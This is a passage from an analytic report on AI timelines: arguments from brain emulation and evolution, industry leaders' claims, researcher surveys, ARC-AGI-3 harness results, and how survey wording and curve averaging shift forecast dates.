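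For brain emulation, people would have to scan a brain finely enough to see its connections. They would then have to turn the scans into a model by tracing each cell through the images, finding the synapses (the junctions between neurons), identifying the types of cell and estimating how each one responds to signals. They would also need enough computing power to run the model, and a simulated body and surroundings for it to act in. In 2008, neuroscientists' models were usually far simpler than the systems they represented. The exceptions were small networks, such as those that control a lobster's stomach and a lamprey's swimming. Carboncopies, a group concerned with brain emulation, reports many technical advances since then.

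Unlike the argument from the brain's existence, the argument from brain emulation comes with something close to a research route. Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that emulation has a well-defined goal that people could apparently reach by extending existing technology, whereas AI in general had no clear measure of the distance left. But they called their roadmap a first draft, and it is hard to say how long the work would take until we know how much detail a copy of a brain needs.

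Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, estimated when brain emulation might arrive. A Monte Carlo model runs the same calculation many times with different random values for whatever is uncertain, and counts how often each result occurs. Sandberg's model gave a significant chance that emulation would arrive before 2064, if it is feasible. That date depends on his assumptions about funding, scanning, neuroscience and computing power, since Chalmers's premises give no reason to favour 2064 over 2264.

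### What evolution found

Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight or understanding, so it seems that people, who have some of both, should be able to do it too. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, spell out what this argument needs:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then producing human intelligence is not hard for evolution.
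3. If it is not hard for evolution, then it is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before too long.
5. So engineers will produce human-level AI before too long.

"Not hard" here means that a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human brains, and that evolution follows this path on most planets with life.

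There are good reasons to expect engineers to search more efficiently than evolution did. They can run their machines on electricity without first inventing the chemistry by which cells get energy. They can aim at intelligence directly, whereas natural selection also favours other traits, such as resistance to parasites, and often works against intelligence when a bigger brain needs more food or takes longer to mature. They can also abandon a design that has stopped improving and start again.

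Still, Shulman and Bostrom warn that the step from what evolution achieved to what engineers could achieve depends on optimism about engineers, for which the history of life provides no evidence. With enough of that optimism, the argument does not need evolution, because sufficiently clever engineers could solve problems that evolution could not.

Engineers could also rerun evolution on computers, which would at least be a definite method. But Shulman and Bostrom estimate that even a century of growth in computing power at the historical rate would not be enough, unless people found ways to do it with far less computation.

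### The planets where nobody is asking

The premise that intelligence is not hard for evolution to produce is less safe than our own existence makes it look, as Shulman and Bostrom show. Suppose intelligent life were so unlikely that it arose on only one planet in a trillion. The inhabitants of that planet would still find that evolution had produced them, just as we do, and nobody would be on the other planets to notice the failure. This is an observation selection effect, because the evidence people can have depends on their being there to collect it.

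Suppose there are a billion planets suitable for life and two hypotheses about the chance that intelligence evolves on any one of them.

| | Intelligence evolves easily | Intelligence evolves rarely |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per suitable planet | 0.5 | 0.000001 |
| Expected number of planets with intelligent life | 500,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Share of those planets whose inhabitants find that evolution produced intelligence there | 100% | 100% |

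If an astronomer picked one of the billion planets at random and found intelligent life on it, she would have overwhelming evidence for the easy hypothesis, because her discovery would be 0.5 ÷ 0.000001 = 500,000 times as likely if that hypothesis were true. But we are considering the Earth because we live on it, not because someone picked it at random.

Philosophers have proposed two main rules for reasoning from one's own existence, and they give very different answers here. The Self-Sampling Assumption tells observers to reason as if they were a random sample from all the observers in some suitable class, such as all intelligent beings that evolved. Under either hypothesis, every member of that class finds that evolution produced intelligence on its planet. The discovery is equally likely both ways, so it leaves the odds as they were:

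odds after = odds before × (1 ÷ 1)

The Self-Indication Assumption adds that people should treat their own existence as evidence that there are many observers like them, in proportion to the number. If every inhabited planet has about the same population, the easy hypothesis implies 500 million observers for every thousand that the rare one implies:

odds after = odds before × (500,000,000 ÷ 1,000) = odds before × 500,000

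Take someone who starts out giving the easy hypothesis one chance in a thousand. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption she still gives it one in a thousand after reflecting that she exists. Under the Self-Indication Assumption she is now 99.8% sure of it. (The self-sampling result requires a universe big enough for intelligence to be nearly certain to arise somewhere under both hypotheses, as it is with a billion planets.)

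Neither rule is obviously right. Shulman and Bostrom compare them in a case where God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each alone in a numbered room. Someone who follows the Self-Sampling Assumption gives heads and tails even odds until she learns her room number. If the number is ten or lower, she becomes 99% sure of heads, because everyone would have such a number after heads but only 1% of people would after tails. Someone who also accepts the Self-Indication Assumption thinks tails is a hundred times as likely as heads when she knows only that she exists, and moves to even odds if she learns that her number is ten or lower.

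The rule behind her answer after seeing the number has strange consequences, though that answer may seem the more sensible one. Anyone who follows the rule and gives any positive probability to a world with infinitely many observers like herself has to become certain that she lives in such a world. The rule would also make us nearly certain that intelligence evolves easily before we had looked at any fossils. It would be odd for confidence in human-level AI to depend on a rule like this.

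### Octopuses and locks

People who prefer the Self-Sampling Assumption can still learn something from the history of life. The selection effect guarantees that every step needed for human intelligence happened at least once among our ancestors, but not that any step happened twice or on another branch of the family tree.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like animal with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses have since evolved large nervous systems, and they can remember, communicate visually and use tools. Crows and elephants also evolved their intelligence largely independently of humans. So evolving that degree of intelligence from a primitive nervous system is probably not very hard, at least on Earth.

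This leaves gaps at the start and end of the path to human intelligence. As far as Shulman and Bostrom could tell, nervous systems evolved only once, so their origin might have taken extraordinary luck. Only the human lineage has gone from a crow's level of intelligence to a human's, although humans may have prevented others from doing so by occupying the niche first. An octopus's brain may also work in a way that could never be scaled up to human intelligence, much as making a chess program better at chess would never enable it to write novels.

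The timing of evolution offers further evidence. Brandon Carter and Robin Hanson studied what happens when intelligence requires a series of "hard steps", each of which would on average take longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing n such steps within a time t is proportional to tⁿ. So among the planets that complete them before their habitable period T runs out, the share that have finished by time t is

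(t ÷ T)ⁿ

Intelligence took about four-fifths of the Earth's habitable period to evolve, and a little over a billion years of that period remain. If evolving intelligence required seven hard (very improbable) steps, 0.8⁷ or about 21% of the planets that completed them would have done so this early. With twenty steps, the share would be about 1%, and with a hundred, about two in ten billion. It is therefore very unlikely that our ancestors needed dozens of hard steps. Shulman and Bostrom add that at most one hard step probably occurred in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

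The calculation limits the number of hard steps but hardly limits the difficulty of any one of them. Hanson compares the steps to locks that a burglar must pick by trial and error within an hour. If we hear only from burglars who succeed, a lock that would normally take a million years seems to have taken about as long as one that would normally take ten hours. Similarly, our past could include one extremely hard step that we can't tell was hard from how long it took. AI engineers could ignore that step if it was the origin of cells, but they might have to solve the same problem if it was the design of the neuron. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that under the Self-Sampling Assumption the evidence perhaps moderately supports the view that intelligence was not hard to evolve.

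### A claimed proof that nobody can learn it

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) accept that human thought may be a kind of computation. They deny that this makes it practical to build a machine that thinks like a human, and they claim to have proved that doing so is "intrinsically computationally intractable", meaning that the work required grows so fast with the size of the problem that no realistic computer can keep up.

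Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, sets out the proof and explains where he thinks it fails. It concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw as many samples as she likes of situations paired with what a person did in them. From these she has to find a program A, no longer than some fixed length, that satisfies

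Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| ÷ |B| + ε

Here s is a situation, A(s) is what the program does in it, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the subset that would pass as human in s. If five out of a thousand possible replies would pass as human, a random guess succeeds 0.5% of the time, and the program only has to beat that by a margin ε, which can be small as long as it does not shrink too fast as the problem grows. This is a very low standard for human-level AI, so a proof that Dr. Ingenia cannot meet it would be impressive.

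The proof links Dr. Ingenia's task to a problem that computer scientists believe is intractable. In that problem, someone receives sample questions with their yes-or-no answers and is promised that either some short, fast program gets every answer right or no short program does noticeably better than chance. They must tell which is true. Anyone with a method for Dr. Ingenia's task could apply it to the samples and check whether the resulting program beats chance. That would solve the problem, so if the problem is intractable, no such method can exist.

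Guerzhoy objects that the samples in the intractable problem can come from almost any source, including a code designed to be unlearnable. Dr. Ingenia's method only has to work on human behaviour, which is full of structure. People's chess moves, for example, nearly always obey the rules. So the proof shows that no method can learn everything, which computer scientists already knew, but it doesn't settle whether some method can learn to behave like a person.

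To show that the proof is flawed, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with the labels of photographs in ImageNet, a well-known collection of images. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also show that computers cannot learn to label those photographs. But they learned to do so more than a decade ago, with a type of neural network whose design suits images. Human behaviour may or may not have structure that some other design could exploit in the same way, and Guerzhoy notes that he has not proved that learning it is tractable either.

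In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), Guerzhoy considers the broader claim that no physical process can tractably produce beings with human-level language. Evolution produced us, so someone who believes this must either suppose that an astronomically unlikely event took place on Earth or give up P ≠ NP, the standard but unproven assumption on which such intractability results depend. He thinks it more reasonable to doubt the assumption.

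This only partly answers van Rooij and colleagues. Evolution could have been a tractable way to produce minds even if Dr. Ingenia's method is not, because evolution did not learn from recordings of human behaviour. Guerzhoy also recognises that someone who believes minds arose through an unlikely event can appeal to the selection effect, because the event must have happened wherever anyone is discussing it, however unlikely it was.

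Guerzhoy also finds that many other arguments against language models, once he restates them precisely, are claims about learning. According to these arguments, a computer could produce human-level language and a neural network could represent the necessary program, but a language model could not learn that program from a feasible amount of data. If these arguments are right, one popular method will fall short, but human-level AI remains possible in principle.

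### Why none of these arguments gives a date

Hans Moravec, one of the first to argue from evolution, compared human-level AI to heavier-than-air flight. Birds, bats and insects had shown that flight was possible long before people managed it, and he thought animal intelligence should give us confidence that we could achieve the same "in short order". But flying animals were evidence only that people could build flying machines, not that they would do so soon. The ancient Greeks had the same evidence in 500 BC, about 2,400 years before the Wright brothers flew.

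The arguments from evolution and emulation suggest upper limits on how hard it is to build human-level AI. If emulation would work, building human-level AI is no harder than copying a brain. If evolution was not unusually lucky, it is probably no harder than a search that blind selection completed within a few billion years. These limits are useful to someone who suspects the problem is hopeless, but they are compatible with success in 2030 or in 2500. Estimating a date also requires knowing how fast research is progressing, and the arguments give no information about that.

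By "before long" Chalmers means within centuries, which is about the strongest claim his premises could support. He also said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades of 2010, but thought it more likely than not before 2100. Neither of these narrower estimates follows from his arguments. He thought the main obstacle was finding the right algorithms and that nobody had come close to finding them, so he too gave dates without knowing a route.

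Good arguments that human-level AI is feasible can still change a forecast a great deal, because people who seriously doubt its feasibility will put the year by which they give it a 50% chance decades later, or name no year at all. These arguments may help explain why so few of Müller and Bostrom's respondents chose "never" for the 50% question, but they cannot explain the particular years the others gave.

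## Is a research route known now?

Someone who knew a research route to human-level AI could estimate a date from the work left to do, and some heads of AI companies say, or come close to saying, that they know one. Their route is based on large language models, which are neural networks that developers train to predict text and then train further to answer questions, work through problems and use tools. Experts disagree about whether more scaling and refinement will turn these models into human-level AI or whether a new idea is still needed.

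### Five people with companies

Sam Altman, who has to raise the money for OpenAI's data centres, made the plainest claim to know a route when he wrote on his blog in January 2025 that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". He did not list the remaining steps, so nobody outside the company could check whether they would be enough. By January 2026 he had said the field was already starting to slip past AGI towards superintelligence, according to Kahn (2026), in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*.

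Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic sells the Claude models, has mostly predicted results. At Davos in January 2026, he said that AI would replace the work of all software developers within a year and do Nobel-level research in several fields within two years. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones, "is starting to happen across the industry". Fortune (2025) pointed out that forecasts like these help justify spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computing hardware.

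Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and leads the development of Google's Gemini models, thinks something is probably missing. He told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, that AGI may need "one or two more big breakthroughs". His candidates were:

- continual learning, meaning that a model goes on learning from experience after its developers have finished training it
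- better memory
- more efficient use of the context window, which is the material a model can take into account at one time
- better long-term reasoning and planning

Hassabis did not rule out that scaling existing ideas would be enough to reach AGI, but said that if pushed, he would bet against it. He was sure that large models would be a key component of AGI, but not that they would be all of it. He gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving within the decade. His view also suits his employer, DeepMind, whose advantage, he said, is a large research staff that lets it pursue both scaling and new ideas.

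Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks language models will never reach human-level intelligence. He left Meta in November 2025 to found AMI Labs, which is developing a rival method. He argues that language models have done so well because language is easy. They can pass a bar exam, but nobody has a robot that can do the housework. He says that to act sensibly, a system has to predict the results of its actions, which requires what he calls a world model. AMI Labs hopes to build one by training a system on video to predict what happens to objects rather than to individual pixels. In September 2026 LeCun was still calling language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to the French outlet Alliancy.

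Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, now runs Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that has raised billions of dollars for research and has much less computing power than its rivals. In a podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, he said that the age of scaling was giving way to an age of research, because models generalise far worse than people do. He thought a system that learns as well as a human was five to twenty years away. He also said he had ideas for fixing this problem but could not discuss them freely.

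All five hold the view that is best for their own business, so none of them is impartial. That doesn't show that any of them is wrong, since people also start companies because of what they already believe. LeCun says his view made him unpopular at Meta while he still worked there.

None of them has published a list of steps that would take a language model to human-level AI, either. Hassabis comes closest, but he lists things that models cannot yet do well, and a person can identify those weaknesses without knowing how to fix them. Altman and Sutskever may know more than they have said. If so, one company could have a research route while everyone else, including most of the experts who answer surveys, has to forecast without knowing it.

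### What three-quarters of researchers doubted

Researchers with less at stake have mostly sided with the sceptics. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a professional society, conducted the survey of 475 people mentioned earlier and published it in March 2025 with a report by 24 experienced researchers. According to AAAI (2025), 67% of the respondents worked or studied mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. About a fifth were students, and just over half were in North America.

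The 76% who answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely" were judging whether "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI, according to Brookings, an American think tank. TechSpot reports that one reason for the doubt is that researchers see diminishing returns from spending on ever-larger models.

News reports give the 76% as a share of all 475 respondents, but it may be a share of fewer. Respondents chose which of the report's themes to answer questions about. Only 55% chose reasoning, and 31% chose robots and other AI with a body. If AGI was also optional, the 76% covers only those who chose to answer questions about it.

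The same problem affects the survey's other well-known result, which concerns symbolic methods. These methods apply explicit rules to symbols, like the programs that Dreyfus criticised. Of those who answered, 61.8% said that human-level reasoning would require at least half of the techniques in a system to be symbolic. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* presents this as the opinion of over 60% of researchers. But only 55% of the sample chose the reasoning questions, so the 61.8% is about 160 people, or a third of the sample. It is also unclear what "half" means here, since respondents might have been thinking of half the code, half the computing time or half the credit.

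Francesca Rossi, who led the panel, thinks that AGI, if it ever comes, will combine neural networks with structured reasoning. In Brodsky's *Beyond big models*, she describes a design in which a language model proposes an answer and a symbolic component checks its logic. She works at IBM, which is developing systems of this kind, so the optimists are not the only ones with commercial interests.

Someone can doubt that scaling is enough and still expect AGI soon. The question about scaling concerned one method and mentioned no date, so someone who expects a breakthrough in 2028 and AGI in 2030 should answer "very unlikely", as should someone who expects neither this century. Hassabis would probably have been among the 76%, though he gives AGI even odds within the decade.

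It is also hard to say what counts as a current approach. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that what he calls scaling up "also involves innovation". Suppose engineers give a language model a better memory and it then reaches human level. Two researchers who agree on these facts could still give opposite answers to the survey, because one thinks scaling worked and the other thinks it failed until somebody added the missing part.

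The survey is also old for this field, since the panel worked between the summer of 2024 and the spring of 2025. Later in 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. In February 2026, Hassabis was still complaining that models good enough for Olympiad gold also make mistakes in elementary mathematics, according to Observer's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026). So the Olympiad results wouldn't necessarily have changed the respondents' minds, but the results from 2026 are harder to dismiss.

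### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by experiment, then plan how to win. People can solve all of the games. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.5%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%.

That is the like-for-like comparison, but Astra scored much higher with the Provider Adapter harness, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains. A harness is software that passes the model the state of the game and controls what it keeps from one turn to the next. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for Astra, preserves the model's own reasoning between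 turns, and condenses the record of a long game so that the model can keep using it. The table gives Astra's scores by how much reasoning ARC Prize allowed it.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

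TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* highlights that Astra scored 34 points higher in OpenAI's harness with reasoning effort set to "none" than in the standard harness at maximum effort. So what Astra mostly lacked in the standard harness was a better way to retain its earlier work. OpenAI had made a similar complaint in July about the scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model scored three times as high when it could retain its reasoning and condense long records.

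Hassabis's list includes memory and the efficient use of context. In these games at least, engineers worked around much of the model's weakness in these areas with software outside it.

The test's designers were surprised too, because they had expected AI to need many more moves than people, even once it could win. At maximum effort in OpenAI's harness, Astra used fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels.

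Results like these can refute a claim about what a method cannot do. For example, a single language model that works out the rules of an unfamiliar game disproves the claim that language models never will. But no score can show that a method will reach human level. ARC Prize said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it does not claim that Astra is AGI. The games are small and closed-ended, and the same move in the same position always has the same effect.

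The score also doesn't show how OpenAI achieved it. The gain since March might have come from more computing power and training with existing methods, or from a new idea of the kind the sceptics had said was necessary. If it came from a new idea, the progress would be real, and the sceptics would also have been right about scaling.

### The gaps that remain

According to The Decoder, the AAAI panel named five weaknesses: long-term planning, continual learning, memory for particular past events, reasoning about cause and effect, and dealing with the physical world. Systems have clearly improved on some of these. For example, while playing a game, Astra wrote a compact description of how the game's objects behaved and used it to plan long sequences of moves. ARC Prize calls these descriptions "symbolic world models", which counts against LeCun's claim in January that current systems could not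 build a world model.

He could fairly answer that he meant the real world. Far more happens in a kitchen than in a puzzle, and a dropped glass does not always break the same way. His example of the missing household robot still holds, though Sharma's *Current AI systems lack consistency, continual learning, says DeepMind CEO* reports that Hassabis expects major advances in robotics within two or three years.

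The lack of continual learning looks like the hardest gap to close. Developers train a model, freeze it and release it. Astra could use its notes on what it had found out earlier in a game, but the model itself did not change. With good enough notes, this may not matter much for a task that takes a day, but it probably matters more for a profession that takes people ten years to learn.

Experts disagree about how close this gap is to closing. Hassabis said in January 2026 that the problem "has not been cracked yet". *Continual Learning*, a 2025 blog post, is more pessimistic. It argues that there has been no measurable progress on storing long-term memories, which makes it impossible to predict when AGI will arrive.

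Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward and penalty), thinks he and his former student Khurram Javed already have a route to human-level AI. Neural networks tend to lose what they knew before when they learn something new, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Sutton says their algorithm makes this problem "totally curable", according to *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast page from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. He also says that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. The two men have a commercial interest in both claims, because they have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that never stop learning. But if Sutton is right about the algorithm, the breakthrough has already happened, and the remaining task is to make it work in a model as large as today's best.

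### Could machines find the missing steps?

A company that lacks a breakthrough might get one by building AI that does AI research. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked 25 researchers in August and September 2025 whether this would work. Seven were at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were at universities, and five were at other firms or nonprofits.

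Seventeen of the experts described much the same sequence, in which AI first speeds up programming, then takes over pieces of research under human direction, and finally runs whole research projects by itself. They disagreed about whether a clear path leads to the last stage. Researchers at the leading companies mostly thought that steady improvement would reach it, while academics more often saw obstacles that only a conceptual breakthrough would remove. Nearly all accepted that AI could one day improve itself without human help.

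Fifteen of the 25 participants distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. One doctoral student argued that nobody can tell in advance which idea will transform a field, that most ideas are mediocre, and that models learn what is typical of their training data rather than what is exceptional. Two other participants thought that AI could easily produce ideas, and that the hard part was telling the good ones from the bad.

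A professor took the opposite view. He pictured a huge automated search through all the choices that go into building and training a model, and saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work.

Both may be right, because they were talking about different kinds of discovery. A search works well when someone has already laid out the choices. In 1938, a computer could have tried every possible propeller shape without finding the jet engine. So whether automated research could supply the missing steps depends on what they are. If continual learning can be achieved by trying ten thousand variations on known training methods, an AI that programs competently might well find the right one. If AI lacks the ability to have original ideas, people would have to work out how to supply it themselves, because an AI would need that ability to make the discovery.

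Mathematics offers some later evidence. According to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), AI systems helped produce a string of major results within ten days in November 2026, including a computer-checked proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had gone unproven for 167 years. These claims are extraordinary, and they rest on one trade-press report. Even if they hold up, people chose the problems and supplied the initial strategies, and Hassabis considers finding the right question much harder than answering it. Mathematicians can also have a computer check a finished proof line by line, whereas AI researchers often have to train a large model to find out whether a promising idea works.

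The interviews are better evidence of how researchers reason than of how many hold each view. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and found ten of the 25 participants through acquaintances and recommendations. They also used Anthropic's Claude to sort the transcripts by position, so the division between companies and universities depends partly on how a language model classified what people said. One participant who used to work at a leading company attributed the division to people inside having watched one objection after another turn out to be false. Researchers at the companies also said that believers often leave academia to join them, and more sceptical participants pointed out that the companies have investors to impress.

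Some people at the companies also use "route" more loosely than this report does. In *What comes after AGI?*, Genewein (2026), a scientist at Google DeepMind, sets out four pathways from AGI to superintelligence: scaling, better coordination among AI agents, AI that improves itself, and "technological paradigm shifts". People say similar things about reaching AGI. But a paradigm shift that nobody has made yet is not a route in this report's sense, because nobody can name its steps.

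### Routes that ran out

AI researchers have believed they had a route before. In the 1970s and 1980s, many thought it was expert systems, programs that apply rules from human specialists. Mycin, which a group at Stanford University built in the 1970s, used several hundred rules to choose antibiotics. When outside judges compared its treatment of ten meningitis cases with that of Stanford's specialists, they rated Mycin at least as highly. The way to make a program more intelligent therefore seemed to be to write down more knowledge.

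Digital Equipment Corporation used an expert system to work out which parts each customer's computer needed, and it saved the company a lot of money. But by the late 1980s the system had more than ten thousand rules, and staff had to keep revising them as the products changed. Expert systems also failed abruptly on cases their rules didn't cover, because they lacked the common sense that human experts rely on in such cases.

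In 1984 the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat set out to write that common sense down too, in a project called Cyc. In 1986 he estimated that the remaining work would take 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. His team eventually wrote tens of millions of rules, but Cyc still did not have the common sense of an ordinary person.

The Japanese government took a related route with its Fifth Generation project, which began in 1982 and cost about $400 million over ten years. It planned to build computers that used many processors at once to draw logical inferences very fast, and that would eventually converse and translate. The engineers built the machines, but by then ordinary computers were fast enough that hardly anyone wanted special ones, and faster inference had not led to an understanding of language.

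In both projects, people named the steps and carried out a large part of them, but they were wrong to believe that those steps would be enough. Nobody can check such a belief in advance, including the belief that language models need only more scaling. Anyone who says a route is known is therefore making a forecast. AAAI blames over-promising for the field's "winters", the periods when funding and interest fell sharply.

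Language models are a much stronger candidate for a route to human-level AI than Cyc was. Expert systems failed largely because people had to write in all the knowledge by hand, whereas language models acquire theirs from text. Language models have also kept improving across many kinds of task at once, which expert systems never did. These advantages don't show that the gaps in continual learning and physical skill will close in the same way. If the AAAI respondents who want symbolic methods back are right, some of what Lenat and the Japanese engineers were working on may still be part of the route.

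## How far do the dates depend on how the question is put?

Researchers do not agree on a route to human-level AI, so the dates they give must rest at least partly on something else. Rewording the question is one way to test how firm those dates are. A driver on her way to Leeds should give consistent answers whether a friend asks how likely she is to arrive by six or by what time she has an even chance of arriving. If AI researchers' estimates are as firm as hers, rewording the question should make little difference. AI Impacts ran this test in its surveys by putting differently worded questions to randomly chosen groups.

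### Four rounds of one survey

In 2016 and 2022, AI Impacts invited people who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences, to take its survey. In 2023 and 2024 it added three more conferences and a journal. The table gives the year in which respondents' average probability reached 50%, for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI, machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people) and for full automation of labour (FAOL, the same for every occupation).

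| Round | Respondents | Response rate | HLMI | FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The dates for the first three rounds come from Grace and colleagues. AI Impacts collected the answers for the fourth in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. So when Sarma and colleagues reviewed the field in early 2026, the newest large survey they could cite was from October 2023.

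According to Portfolio, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations for the fourth round and received 2,052 replies. It then removed the replies from people it had invited by mistake, nearly a quarter of the total, which left 1,580. Portfolio also gives 2059 rather than 2060 for HLMI in the 2022 round, a difference that rounding could explain.

The new venues don't seem to explain the earlier dates in 2023. In that round, 58% of respondents had published at one of the two original conferences, and Grace and colleagues found that these respondents' opinions were very similar to those of the whole sample.

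No respondent answered every question. In 2023, 1,714 people gave dates for HLMI and 774 gave dates for FAOL. Half of all respondents got the fixed-years framing throughout (how likely is it within ten years?) and half got the fixed-probabilities framing (in how many years will it be 50% likely?). The survey assigned these framings at random, so a large difference between the groups' answers is very unlikely to come from differences in the people themselves.

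### Every task and every job

The gap between HLMI and FAOL is the largest effect of wording in these surveys. Respondents expect FAOL later than HLMI, even though machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what causes the gap, but they point to two differences between the questions besides the definitions.

One difference between the questions is that only the HLMI question included the assumption that science continues without major disruption. Someone who fears a world war should therefore give a later date for FAOL. But this can't explain much of the gap. In 2023 the average probability of HLMI was 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047, or about 30% by 2037 if it rose steadily. The average probability of FAOL by 2037 was only 10%. If the missing assumption were the only cause, respondents would have to expect disasters to prevent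 two-thirds of the successes that would otherwise occur within fourteen years.

The other difference is that the FAOL group answered preliminary questions. They first predicted when machines could fully take over the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then had to think of an existing occupation that would be among the last to be fully automated. Someone who has just thought about a job that is hard to automate may well give a later date than someone who has read only the words "every task". AI Impacts could test this by asking the same preliminary questions before the HLMI question.

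The answers still carry some information. Between 2022 and 2023, the predicted wait for HLMI fell from 37 years to 24, and the predicted wait for FAOL fell from 142 years to 93. Different people answered the two questions, yet both waits shrank by about 35%. The obvious explanation is that ChatGPT's release and other events that year persuaded researchers that the field was moving faster than they had thought.

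Between 2016 and 2022, the date for HLMI moved one year earlier, while the date for FAOL moved 28 years later. Researchers therefore seem to have become slightly more optimistic if judged by the HLMI question, but less optimistic if judged by the FAOL question.

Respondents also dated individual tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song. If they had worked out the HLMI date from the dates of smaller achievements, the two should have moved together. Between 2022 and 2023, the HLMI date moved thirteen years earlier, while the dates for 32 such tasks moved one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. Some of this difference is to be expected, because respondents already thought most of the tasks would be feasible within about ten years and could not bring those dates forward by much more than that. But a general speed-up does not easily explain why 11 of the dates moved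 later.

### From three answers to a curve

Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, and AI Impacts calculated the dates in the table from these pairs in two steps.

The first step is to fit a gamma distribution to each person's pairs. This is a family of curves with two adjustable numbers, a shape k and a scale θ, in which the chance of arrival at about time t is proportional to

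t^(k−1) × e^(−t/θ)

A larger k makes the probability slower to get going, and a larger θ stretches the whole curve out in time. Adding up the chances from now until year t gives the probability that the machines will have arrived by then. When k is 4, this comes to

P(by t) = 1 − e^(−x) × (1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6), where x = t/θ

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the median answers in the 2016 round were a 10% chance of FAOL being feasible within 50 years, a 50% chance within 100 and a 90% chance within 200. For a respondent who gave all three answers, a curve with k = 4 and θ = 28 is close to the best fit.

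| Years from now | Her answer | The fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10% | 11% |
| 100 | 50% | 48% |
| 200 | 90% | 93% |

The curve misses each of her three answers slightly, because no setting of a gamma curve's two parameters fits all three. It reaches 50% after 103 years instead of the 100 she named. The averaging can introduce a much larger distortion.

In the second step, AI Impacts averages everyone's probabilities for each year. Suppose the only other respondent is much more optimistic, with a curve that has k = 4 and θ = 5.5 and reaches 50% after about 20 years.

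| Years from now | First respondent | Second respondent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1% | 49% | 25% |
| 41 | 6% | 94% | 50% |
| 100 | 48% | 100% | 74% |
| 200 | 93% | 100% | 96% |

Averaging these two people's answers would give the headline "50% in 41 years", even though one thinks it very unlikely that human-level AI will exist by then and the other is nearly sure it will. The real averages combine hundreds of curves, but those curves are also far apart, and AI Impacts says that individuals "disagreed a lot". A larger sample makes the average more precise but doesn't reduce the disagreement among respondents.

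Averaging may have moved the 2016 survey's date for FAOL considerably. The median answer of 100 years would give 2116, but the averaged curve gave 2136. Some of the twenty-year difference probably comes from the fixed-years group, which gave later answers. Those answers are included in the averaged curve but not in the median, because only the fixed-probabilities group named years.

Gamma curves also misrepresent anyone who thinks HLMI may never arrive, because every such curve climbs to 100%. Suppose someone believes there is a 35% chance that HLMI is impossible. She puts the probability that it arrives at 30% within 10 years, 40% within 20 and 60% within 50, and would not go above 65% for any date. A gamma curve with k = 0.5 and θ = 135 fits her three answers to within two percentage points, but it then rises to 78% after 100 years and 91% after 200. The averaging therefore treats her as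 nearly certain that HLMI will eventually arrive.

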